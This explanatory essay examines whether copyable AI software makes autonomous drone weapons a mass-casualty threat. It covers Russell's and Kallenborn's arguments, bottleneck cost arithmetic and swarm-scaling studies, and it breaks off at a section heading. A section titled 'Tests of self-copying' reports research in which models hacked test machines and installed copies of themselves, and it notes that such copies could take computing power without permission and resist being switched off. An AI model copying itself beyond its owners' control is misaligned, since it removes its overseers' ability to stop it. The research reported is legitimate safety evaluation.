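# Scalable AI as a military threat: can software be multiplied into the power to kill on a mass scale?

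## What "scalable" means and where the forecast came from

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, plan operations, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Since the mid-2010s, a number of AI researchers have warned that such software will become a military threat because it is scalable, meaning that once a system can do a task, its owner can copy it to do the task many more times. Killing very large numbers of people has usually required either many people to do the killing or a rare, closely guarded weapon such as a nuclear bomb. The researchers argue that if a cheap machine can find and attack a person with nobody steering it, this limit will disappear, because a handful of people could launch a million such machines to attack a million people. Both sides of the debate agree that software can be copied cheaply, but they disagree about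 whether it is good enough to replace soldiers, and whether the machines that carry it can also be produced in the millions and reach their targets.

### Two definitions from 2018

The terms "efficient" and "scalable" come from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. They call an AI system efficient if, after training, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person would. They call it scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it do many more instances of a task it can already do. Their example is facial recognition. Once a system has been developed and trained, it can monitor many camera feeds for much less than the wages of the analysts who would otherwise watch them.

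The definition of "scalable" applies to a system that can already do the task. Copying does not add skill, so a thousand copies of a program that mistakes one face for another will all make that mistake. Brundage and colleagues saw a military version of this problem, in which a trick that fools one machine could make every machine with identical software fail at the same moment. Neither definition covers training. In 2018 machines still needed far more data and practice than people to learn most tasks, so the first copy of a system could be very expensive even where the second cost almost nothing.

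A system can have one of these properties without the other. Even if it costs more per task than a person, or does the task worse, it may still be worth copying if people able or willing to do the task are scarce. At the launch, lead author Miles Brundage listed among his worries AI capabilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour", according to the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. By this reasoning, a weapon could be dangerous without shooting better than a soldier.

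Brundage and colleagues inferred from the efficiency and scalability of AI that attacks would change in character, because AI would ease the trade-off between the number of attacks and the effectiveness of each. In phishing, for example, attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people out of money or passwords. A generic message rarely works, so it has to go to a very large number of strangers to be worthwhile. A message that imitates the victim's own colleague works far more often, but somebody has to research the victim and write it, so nobody could send such messages in bulk. Software that does the research and the writing lets an attacker send many more of them.

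The inference is that a cheap system brings the attack within reach of people who could not afford it before, and that copies let those who could already afford it attack much more often. As the cost of each attempt falls, it also becomes worthwhile to attack people who were not worth targeting before. Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to violence, with the example of a drone swarm that uses facial recognition to kill particular members of a crowd, where an attacker would once have used a less selective weapon.

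The analogy needs care at this last step. A fraudulent message is only information, so another copy of the software amounts to another attack. In the facial recognition example, the cameras are already installed. But a drone has to be built in a factory, and copying its program does not produce a second drone. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might find hardware such as drones and powerful computers costly to obtain even where the software spread easily, and that much of robotics had changed far less over the previous decade than image recognition had. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They called wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast a serious problem, but did not examine them.

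### The forecast from 2015 to 2026

The forecast predates the definitions. In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Nature* that one could expect "platforms deployed in the millions" against which people would have no defense, a line quoted in eeNews Europe's *AI expert say no to autonomous killer robots*. On 28 July that year, at the opening of a large AI conference, researchers announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures.

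The signatories held that weapons able to choose their own targets were feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these would not need expensive or hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not use the word "scalable" or describe the weapons as weapons of mass destruction. Within about a week, an invited essay in Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, used the second term in its title.

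Russell was among the signatories, but six months later he reversed their best-known phrase by using the Kalashnikov as an example of a weapon that does *not* scale. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argued that a million rifles kill on a large scale only if a million soldiers carry them. He called a system scalable if simply having lots more of it increases its impact. This is looser than the definition Brundage and colleagues adopted two years later. They meant that the software scales, whereas Russell meant the whole weapon, including its body, and his definition therefore leaves out the cost of the body. He compared such weapons with nuclear bombs, which grow from tons to megatons of explosive force, though strictly that means making one bomb bigger. Russell kept making the argument in the following years, most visibly through *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about tiny drones that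 hunt people by their faces.

The 2018 study grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors. One was Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The last listed was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Eight years later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones directed by AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026. Amodei worries most about governments using such weapons, whereas the signatories of 2015 expected the great powers to build them and lose control of them, and Russell worried that power would shift toward terrorists and criminals.

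### Autonomous weapons, final guidance, swarms and operator ratios

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The open letter gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people make every targeting decision remotely.

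Diplomats have spent years negotiating the same boundary under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular arms. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. It covers a weapon even if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. Otherwise almost any weapon would fall outside the definition, because a person always specifies roughly what it should look for.

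In September 2026 the group's chair explained how to read the newer version, according to a United Nations transcript. A system's capabilities determine whether it fits the characterization, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between military personnel selecting a particular formation themselves and naming a class of targets from which the system chooses which to attack. A weapon used in the second way remains within the characterization. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript, but did not decide what legal form any instrument should take.

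Final guidance is more limited software that steers a drone through the last part of an attack. It helps when the pilot loses the video link, but a person still chooses the target and usually still flies the drone there. Ten thousand drones with final guidance may therefore need nearly as many people as ten thousand without it. Counting both kinds together as "AI drones" would make an autonomous force look much closer than it is.

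The operator ratio is the number of people needed for each weapon in use. A rifle needs one soldier, and a drone flown by video link needs at least one pilot. Russell's argument depends on this ratio falling almost to zero. A million autonomous weapons, he wrote, would need "just a few people" to acquire and program them, with no pilots and no medical corps. How far the ratio falls depends on who is counted, because people would still have to build, store, move and launch that many weapons.

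A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn 2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", where people coordinate every drone, either live or through a program written in advance. Kallenborn's example of a swarm is a US Defense Department test in which 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively. A mass attack can use ordinary commercial drones, but human attention limits how many drones people can manage at once. A swarm eases that limit but is much harder to build, especially, Kallenborn thinks, for groups without state backing. It also depends on communication among the drones, which an opponent can disrupt.

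The scaling argument does not require autonomous weapons to cooperate as a swarm. A thousand that ignored one another might waste effort on the same target, but they would still be a thousand weapons without pilots.

### Three claims under one word

Writers who call scalable AI a military threat make one of three claims, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for assessing another. Russell claims that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. This claim is about how many people a small group could kill, and it fails if the group cannot get the weapons or if defenses stop most of them.

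Amodei says he fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Such an army might conquer a country or hold down a population while killing relatively few people, so casualty counts are only an indirect measure of this danger. The price of the machines is also less of a safeguard here, because a rich government can afford them.

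Some also claim that copies of software could do mass harm without any weapon, for instance by breaking into the computer systems a society depends on. Such attacks are the easiest to multiply by copying, because they are themselves software, but it is less clear that they would kill many people. In a hypothetical scenario from Brundage and colleagues, malicious software locks people's devices and tens of millions of victims pay to recover them, while heating and other building systems fail in many places. That would be very costly but far short of mass killing. Amodei expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems, but he judges them much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

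### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Russell's claim depends partly on facts and partly on the term "weapon of mass destruction", which governments use loosely. Seth Carus, who studied the term's history, found 20 definitions within the United States government alone. Kallenborn, who reports the count, groups them by approach. Some list types of weapon: nuclear, biological and chemical, and sometimes radiological weapons or high explosives. Others cover any means of causing large-scale death or destruction, and the broadest of these include mass disruption by cyberattack. A few require both a listed type and a large effect.

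Carus preferred a United Nations definition that names atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Autonomous weapons might qualify under that last clause. Kallenborn dates the definition to the General Assembly in 1946. The Assembly referred that January to weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", but the fuller wording comes from a UN commission on conventional armaments in 1948.

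Kallenborn finds fault with every definition. A list of weapon types doesn't explain why each type is on it, so it gives no guidance on whether a new weapon belongs. A definition based only on effect would include the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. He objects to the UN wording because chemical and biological weapons can be very small. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of the poison ricin, and if that is the standard of comparison, handguns qualify. That objection is a little unfair, since the drafters plainly had larger uses in mind, but it does show that they set no threshold.

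The term "weapon of mass destruction" has consequences, though some authors would drop it. The treaties that keep these weapons off the seabed and out of orbit do not define them, so the treaties would automatically cover any weapon added to the category. Kallenborn also points to public opinion. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 percent of Americans favored military involvement in Syria, and 63 percent favored it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Because the question was about chemical weapons, the poll is weak evidence that the wider label would change anyone's opinion.

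Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms do belong in the category, because they could cause mass casualties and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. The second reason seems to conflict with the earlier warnings. The 2015 signatories feared weapons that could selectively kill one ethnic group, and Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more finely targeted. Both worries can be sound, because a weapon could match a face or a description without being able to judge who is a lawful target. But it is odd to group a weapon that kills only the people its owner has listed with the atomic bomb, which is horrifying because it kills everyone nearby.

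Defining weapons of mass destruction by type doesn't settle whether armed drones qualify. A list limited to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons excludes a drone with an explosive charge, while a list that adds high explosives includes it along with every artillery shell. Only a definition by effect leaves questions that evidence can answer, namely how many people such weapons could kill and how few people it would take to send them.

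## How copies of an AI system are multiplied

The first copy of an AI system can cost much more than the second because the developer has to train the system only once. Training adjusts the numbers inside the system, called weights, until it does the task well. The trained weights are an ordinary file, which anyone who has it can copy as cheaply as a film, but each copy needs a computer for as long as it runs.

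### Copies in data centers

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives rough figures for how many specialized chips a leading model needs. Developers commonly use tens of thousands to train one, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The number of copies that can run at once is the total computing power available divided by the power each copy uses. If a company trains a model on 36,000 chips and each copy needs 36, the same chips can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. An army, by contrast, must train each intelligence analyst individually, and training an excellent one takes years.

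Epoch AI models output as proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing power spent on running copies, *T* is the computing power spent on training, and *c* is probably around 1, though Epoch AI is quite unsure of it. With training fixed, doubling *I* doubles the number of copies and so the output. If *c* is around 1, doubling *T* as well gives about four times the original output, because each copy then uses its computing power better. The relation holds only over a limited range. It is also accurate only if a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one, which is reasonable to assume for sorting satellite images but much less so for tasks where copies have to cooperate.

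Developers can often get better answers from a model by giving each copy more computing power, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that this reduces the number of copies they can run at the same time. If the company in the example gave each copy a hundred times as much computing power, it could run ten copies instead of a thousand.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 18 November 2026, the total capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so newer chips must do more of this work per unit of computing power than older ones.

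### Copies carried on machines

A copy in a data center can steer a drone only through a communication link, and an opponent who jams the link cuts the drone off from its software. A weapon that has to work without a link needs its own copy on an onboard computer. The number of working copies then depends on how many small processors somebody has bought and installed.

These processors also restrict what the software can do. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers spread a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model is small, with 26 billion weights, while the largest may have more than 5 trillion. No single box had enough memory for it, and the 15 together ran it slowly. Software that only recognizes a vehicle or follows a moving shape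 is far smaller and can run on a modest processor, but it can interpret far less of its surroundings. An ability that a company demonstrates in a data center may therefore be years from fitting on a cheap drone.

Developers can narrow the gap through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI lists it as one way to spend more on training and less on each copy. This is attractive for weapons because the owner pays for training once but for processors perhaps a million times.

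### The bottleneck rule

Software is only one of the things a force needs, and the scarcest of them sets the limit:

usable units = the smallest of (software copies, onboard computers, airframes, munitions, people available ÷ people needed per unit)

Suppose a force with 10,000 operators wants to launch one million drones at once. If each drone costs $500 and its guidance module, including the onboard computer, costs another $500, the hardware costs $1 billion, excluding munitions, storage and transport. Both prices are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

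In one version of the example, the software provides only final guidance, so every drone needs an operator. In the other, the same module runs software that finds and selects targets, and one operator supervises a hundred drones. Assuming that the same module could run both is generous.

| | One operator per drone | One operator per 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One million drones | $500 million | $500 million |
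| One million guidance modules | $500 million | $500 million |
| One million copies of the software | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Operators needed to use them all at once | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Drones that 10,000 operators can use at once | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If each drone needs its own operator, a force with one million drones and 10,000 operators can use only 10,000 of the drones. Software that lets each operator control 100 drones would allow the same people to use all of them, a hundredfold gain, but would save nothing on hardware. Doubling the force to two million drones would take another $1 billion and another 10,000 operators, while the extra copies of the software would cost almost nothing.

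The module looks like a bargain compared with a million plain drones flown by a million pilots. It adds $500 million to the cost but reduces the number of pilots needed by 990,000. That is about $505 per pilot saved, less than any army would need to recruit, train and house one.

This arithmetic concerns drones in the air at the same moment. A pilot whose drone has destroyed itself can launch another, so 10,000 pilots each flying one drone a day would use up a million drones in 100 days without any autonomy. In a long war, a shortage of pilots therefore slows the killing but does not prevent it. The single huge attack that Russell described, however, does require a very low ratio of operators to drones.

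Once operators are no longer scarce, something else limits the size of the force. If the factories deliver 200,000 modules, the force can launch only 200,000 autonomous drones, however many airframes it has in storage. The limit could also be the ground crew. If moving, preparing and launching the drones takes one person for every 20, a million drones would need 50,000 handlers, five times the number of operators, and better targeting software would not reduce that figure. The ratio of one operator to a hundred drones is also an assumption, which only evidence from the field can test.

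### Why more copies do not bring proportionally more effect

The rule gives the number of weapons a force can launch, but those weapons may accomplish less than their number suggests. Machines that share a task have to coordinate, which usually means communicating. If every drone in a group exchanges messages with every other, ten drones form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form almost half a million. Kallenborn considers handling this information the main limit on swarm size, though he expects that limit to loosen as computing power grows.

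Even in small groups, adding agents can lower success rates and increase communication. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) describes simulated agents that had to find targets and avoid obstacles while sending as little data as possible. Pairs of agents succeeded 45 percent of the time and exchanged about 420 bits per attempt. Groups of eight succeeded 32 percent of the time and exchanged about 2,100 bits. The researchers trained each group size from scratch with identical settings, so some of the decline may reflect settings that suited small groups. When a fifth of the data packets were lost, the agents still kept 85 percent of their normal performance.

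Copies of a language model have similar problems. In tests reported in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance often improved at first, as the copies corrected one another's errors, then peaked and declined as more were added. The amount of text they had to process grew with the square of their number. On logic problems, adding copies lowered accuracy, by about 27 percent between one copy of Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, and eight.

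*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports tests of 260 arrangements of AI agents on six sets of tasks. The number of reasoning turns grew as the number of agents raised to the power 1.724, so doubling a group more than tripled the turns. With a fixed computing budget, groups of more than three or four agents used so much of it on communication that each agent had too little left for reasoning.

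These penalties apply to copies that work together on one problem. Copies that each watch a different camera don't need to coordinate, so their output should grow almost in proportion to their number.

### Swarm size in simulated battles

Drones in a battle lie somewhere between these cases. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of mission millions of times, varying the number of drones and factors such as speed, sensor range, weapon range and rate of loss. They then looked for a formula that would predict each mission's outcome. In all three, they could combine most of these quantities into one number, the "effective swarm size", which expresses how much a given number of drones is worth once their other qualities are taken into account.

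One mission was a battle between an attacking and a defending swarm. As the number of defenders passed a threshold, the share of attackers that survived fell from nearly all to nearly none. Defenders needed about twice the attackers' effective size to win. The attackers' effective size grew in proportion to their number of drones, but doubling their rate of fire increased it only by a factor of about 1.5. Weapon range had the largest effect below a critical value, where the attacking swarm was effectively 10 to 100 times larger and the defenders would have needed that many times more drones to compensate.

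In another mission, 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searched an area in equal strips while the simulation removed some of them at random. A lost vehicle's findings disappeared with it unless it had already passed them to a neighbor. When vehicles could share data and take over a lost neighbor's strip, coverage rose quickly toward 100 percent, after which extra vehicles added almost no coverage. Without sharing, a swarm needed about ten times the effective size to cover 80 percent of the area. However, Clark and colleagues assumed that messages arrived instantly and left packet loss and limited bandwidth for later work.

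The last mission was a chase, inspired by an exercise in which US military academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against each other. The number of scattering targets a swarm could chase before falling behind grew faster than the swarm itself. It rose with the swarm's size to the power 3/2, so twice as many pursuers could handle nearly three times as many targets. This depended on the pursuers dividing up the targets with perfect knowledge of the situation.

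Calculating the best paths for all the pursuers together let five do a job that had previously taken ten. Preliminary results suggest that, with this method, eight times as many targets would need about twice as many pursuers, rather than the four times as many needed under the ordinary method. But the calculation may take too long for a real battle.

Adding copies can therefore bring more or less than proportional returns, depending on the task and the algorithm. Returns were more than proportional in only one mission, where the side chasing the attackers benefited, so the result does not show that attacking swarms would benefit in the same way. Clark and colleagues do not claim a universal law and did not test their formulas on real drones.

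### Identical copies fail together

Brundage and colleagues warn that identical machines could all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 100 drones will fail, and the number will almost always lie between 70 and 130. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, which has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that disables every drone. The average loss is still 100 drones, but there is now a 10 percent chance of losing the whole force.

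An opponent can search for a flaw that all the copies share, and the more copies an army fields, the more the opponent gains by finding one. Kallenborn notes that countermeasures could exploit weaknesses in the algorithms that coordinate a swarm, and that drones without such coordination avoid this danger. But uncoordinated drones can still share other flaws if they run the same weights. These points don't establish how likely a fatal flaw is.

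The owner could train several different systems, so that a trick that defeats one leaves the others working. The owner would then pay for training several times and lose part of the saving that made copying attractive. Copying also makes repairs easier, because engineers can correct a flaw once and send the new weights to every drone still in the depot.

### Tests of self-copying

In all these cases, people make the copies and supply the computers. Several groups have tested whether AI systems could do both themselves. A system that did could take computing power without permission, and its developers might be unable to switch off the copies. It would still have no airframes or munitions, so it would directly increase only one quantity in the bottleneck rule, the number of software copies.

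In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 families of tasks that test four abilities a self-copying system would need: getting hold of its weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new computers, and staying there. On 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at obtaining computing power and poor at setting up copies that would last. The *RepliBench* paper concludes that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

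The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought real attempts would probably fail. In a summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself or would try to unprompted.

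Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on self-copying "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale. The two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, and the field has changed since.

In May 2026 the American AI safety group Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that several models had broken into vulnerable computers in a test network and installed working copies, which then did the same to more computers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The commercial models installed a freely available model instead of themselves, because their own weights stay with the companies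 that own them.

The researchers had instructed the models to do this and had planted the weaknesses the models exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought large models would almost certainly be caught, because moving 100 gigabytes to every new computer creates a lot of noticeable traffic on a company's network.

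Small models would be easier to move, and Anthropic studied them in an experiment in October 2026. Besides using the television boxes, the researchers planted a self-copying program in a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

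Anthropic also estimated that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one infected device would become a million in about two months. But Gemma needed 15 television boxes to run one copy, so a million boxes would support fewer than 70,000 copies, and all of them would be slow.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs and that the target machines required no login. Nolan reports that he wrote, "The experiment was engineered to succeed". His objection is a good reason to doubt that such a program would spread through well-defended networks, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger to household devices, many of which have poor security.

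## The case that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell's argument that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction concerns copies of software that come with a weapon attached. His articles and interviews from 2016 to 2022 keep returning to the same five steps:

1. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets needs no operator.
2. The number of people available therefore no longer limits how many weapons an attacker can launch at once.
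3. Factories can make such weapons cheaply in very large numbers, and their owners can easily store and move them.
4. Defenses will not stop most of them.
5. Somebody will want to use them against people on a mass scale.

All five have to hold. If factories cannot produce enough machines, or if defenses stop nearly all of them, autonomous weapons could still be cruel and destabilizing, but a few people could not use them to kill as many as a nuclear bomb does.

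### From no operator to no limit

Russell explained the link between autonomy and scale in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Google, he said, serves a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software contains a loop that repeats the same task for each customer. When the company needs more hardware, it buys it. He argued that the same applies once machines make the decision to kill, and that "you can have as much death as you want".

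The comparison with Google holds for labor, since autonomous attacks, like searches, would not need a person to approve each one. It is weaker for hardware. The same Google computers can answer millions of queries, but a drone that destroys itself in an attack can be used only once, so a billion attacks would take a billion drones. People also choose to use Google, while people under attack would hide or shoot back.

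In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell assumed that doing a thousand times as much would take a thousand times the hardware. He claimed that killing would come to depend on money instead of manpower, not that it would cost nothing.

He also told Crowder that autonomy starts to matter when an attack uses tens of thousands of drones, too many for people to pilot. An attacker with a few dozen may as well use human pilots, who were still better than software in 2017. An attack with a handful of drones, however shocking, is therefore poor evidence for or against his argument.

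Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark went further in a joint article of January 2018, quoted at length in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They called the ability of a few people to launch unlimited numbers of weapons "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Autonomy does remove the need for a pilot for each weapon, but a weapon that chooses its own targets may still need a ground crew.

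The weapons would not have to work especially well. Russell told Crowder that 90 percent reliability would be enough, and even 50 percent. In the spring 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell called 80 percent perfectly adequate by military standards, whereas a self-driving car must not make any mistakes. He added that an attacker worried about failure could send three weapons instead of one. If each weapon worked 80 percent of the time and failures were independent, all three would fail in an average of 1 attempt in 125. But the attacker would need three times as many machines, and three copies of the same software may well fail for the same reason.

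### The film *Slaughterbots*

By 2017 Russell thought he and his colleagues had failed to get this argument across. He told Crowder that a very senior Defense Department official had assured them, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer system in the *Terminator* films. That was not their concern. Russell decided a film would make the real concern clear, wrote a one-page outline and obtained money from the Future of Life Institute.

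*Slaughterbots* lasts about eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognizes faces and promotes its use in selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

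The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Kallenborn reports that it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre also called the film "very much science fiction" in an op-ed excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017). The joint article of January 2018 was a reply to him.

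Every drone in the film is computer-generated, so the film illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The evidence is Russell's judgment of what engineers could do. In 2017 he thought that his field could, within a few months, build a single harmless drone that found a particular person inside a building, and that a wartime crash program could produce the weapon itself in less than two years. In 2021 he again estimated less than two years, but said he almost wondered why the publicly known technology was not further advanced. Both estimates assume that some government makes the effort, so the time that has passed since does not refute them.

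The fictional executive's prices are harder to believe. He says that a $25 million order could kill half a city. In a city of a million people, each drone could then cost at most $50, even if every one killed someone. The earlier example of a million drones assumed $1,000 for each drone with its guidance module, twenty times as much.

### Cheap weapons need factories first

Russell and his co-authors predicted in 2018 that commercial manufacturers would probably sell tiny autonomous drones for less than the price of an AK-47 rifle. They cited an estimate that the Islamic State group had a budget of $2 billion in 2015, which they thought was probably enough to buy millions of such weapons if they were available on the black market. At $1,000 each, two million weapons would have used up the entire budget, leaving nothing for the group's fighters or the territory it was trying to govern. At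 the price of a rifle, the same budget would have bought several times as many. Whether terrorists could afford an attack on this scale depends on how far mass production lowers the price.

Russell accepts this. He told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that engineers could already build a working prototype and that the barrier was mass production. On the 2021 podcast he said that people would be able to make autonomous weapons by the dozen, which might make a typical terrorist attack ten times deadlier. But he thought nobody could wipe out a city unless governments allowed large-scale manufacturing. He expected terrorists to buy a huge force where they buy rifles, rather than build it from toy drones and downloaded software, and he pointed out that some 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands.

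So although a few people might launch the weapons, a large industry would have to build them first, presumably for governments. The terrorist threat Russell fears would largely disappear if no major power ever ordered small antipersonnel weapons in bulk. His fear also does not extend to expensive machines. He told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks", since a tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city.

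On the podcast, Kallenborn doubted that the more advanced swarms would spread so easily, particularly those that combine small drones with large armed vehicles. He also cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995, whose biological weapons program failed even though the cult had about a billion dollars. Russell replied that the cult had to make its own biological weapons because no company sells them, whereas companies already advertise autonomous drones. This is a good answer for small drones that a group could buy ready-made, though it again depends on somebody mass-producing them.

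### Whether defenses would hold

Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he knew of no effective defense against large swarms. The US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time. Defending drones might intercept attacking ones, but they would have to be almost everywhere an attack might come. He said he knew nothing about classified work, so he based his conclusion on the lack of any publicly known success.

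The 2018 article supported this claim with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to develop countermeasures quickly, but after 40,000 bomber sorties they were still no more than 1.5 percent effective, less than they had been nine months earlier. This shows that desperate need does not guarantee a quick defense, but it is only one case, and there is a counterexample from the same war. In June 1944 Germany began attacking Britain with the V-1 flying bomb, a pilotless weapon, and by the end of August British guns and fighters were destroying most of those that came within reach.

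Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that defenses against drone swarms "abound", citing a count by Bard College's Drone Center of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He argued that a city has far more ways to resist drones than to resist a nuclear explosion or a cloud of nerve agent. He did not claim that these defenses would defeat a swarm. Some methods were still in development, and others work only against certain kinds of drone.

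### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn found fault with every definition of a weapon of mass destruction and asked why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate group. He found three reasons: these weapons can do far more harm than others, they raise moral objections because they cannot spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. He then judged drone swarms against each reason.

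Kallenborn concluded that a swarm can do enough harm to pass any casualty threshold, because its owner can add more drones or arm them more heavily. This test is too easy, since an army with enough soldiers and artillery shells could also pass it. An autonomous swarm differs from an army in how few people it needs, which is Russell's point, but Kallenborn's test does not measure this.

In a later article, Kallenborn wrote that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to match the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. His lowest figure for the deaths there is also 39,000, so he was counting one death per drone. If defenses stopped half the drones and half of the rest failed, the attacker would need 156,000. On the 2021 podcast he spoke more loosely of a million drones reaching the level of Hiroshima or Nagasaki, which would mean that about one drone in 25 killed somebody. He also said that most swarms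 would do far less harm, and that no swarm was likely to match the largest nuclear weapons.

On the moral test, Kallenborn distinguished swarms whose targets people choose from swarms that choose their own. He counted only armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, because software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. It would have to tell a rifle from a rake, and also recognize that a man with a rifle may be a farmer or that a soldier may be too badly wounded to fight. Kallenborn cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected machines to manage some of this within 50 years, but only in narrow circumstances. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks machines may eventually do better than soldiers.

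Large numbers make even a small error rate serious. If each drone had a 0.1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target, 10,000 drones would make about ten such attacks. If the drones share information, one drone's false identification may also spread through the whole swarm.

However, this case depends on autonomous swarms being poor at telling civilians from combatants. If the software improved enough, a swarm would pass the moral test, and by Kallenborn's reasoning it might no longer count as a weapon of mass destruction. Its owner could still order it to attack civilians, and it would kill them more efficiently than before.

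Swarms do not meet the remaining test, because their bullets and explosives kill in ordinary ways. Kallenborn still classified armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they meet the other two. He recognized that a swarm with a single armed drone could hardly cause mass casualties, so he proposed that governments set a threshold using a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the size of their munitions.

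He also asked how well swarms would fill the roles that governments have given weapons of mass destruction. He expected them to be highly effective against unprotected people but poor as a strategic deterrent, a weapon that a country holds to frighten an enemy out of attacking. A deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy who expects to shoot down or disrupt the swarm has less reason to fear it. Large swarms are also noisy and easy to see, and small drones soon run out of power.

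### One drone for every person on Earth

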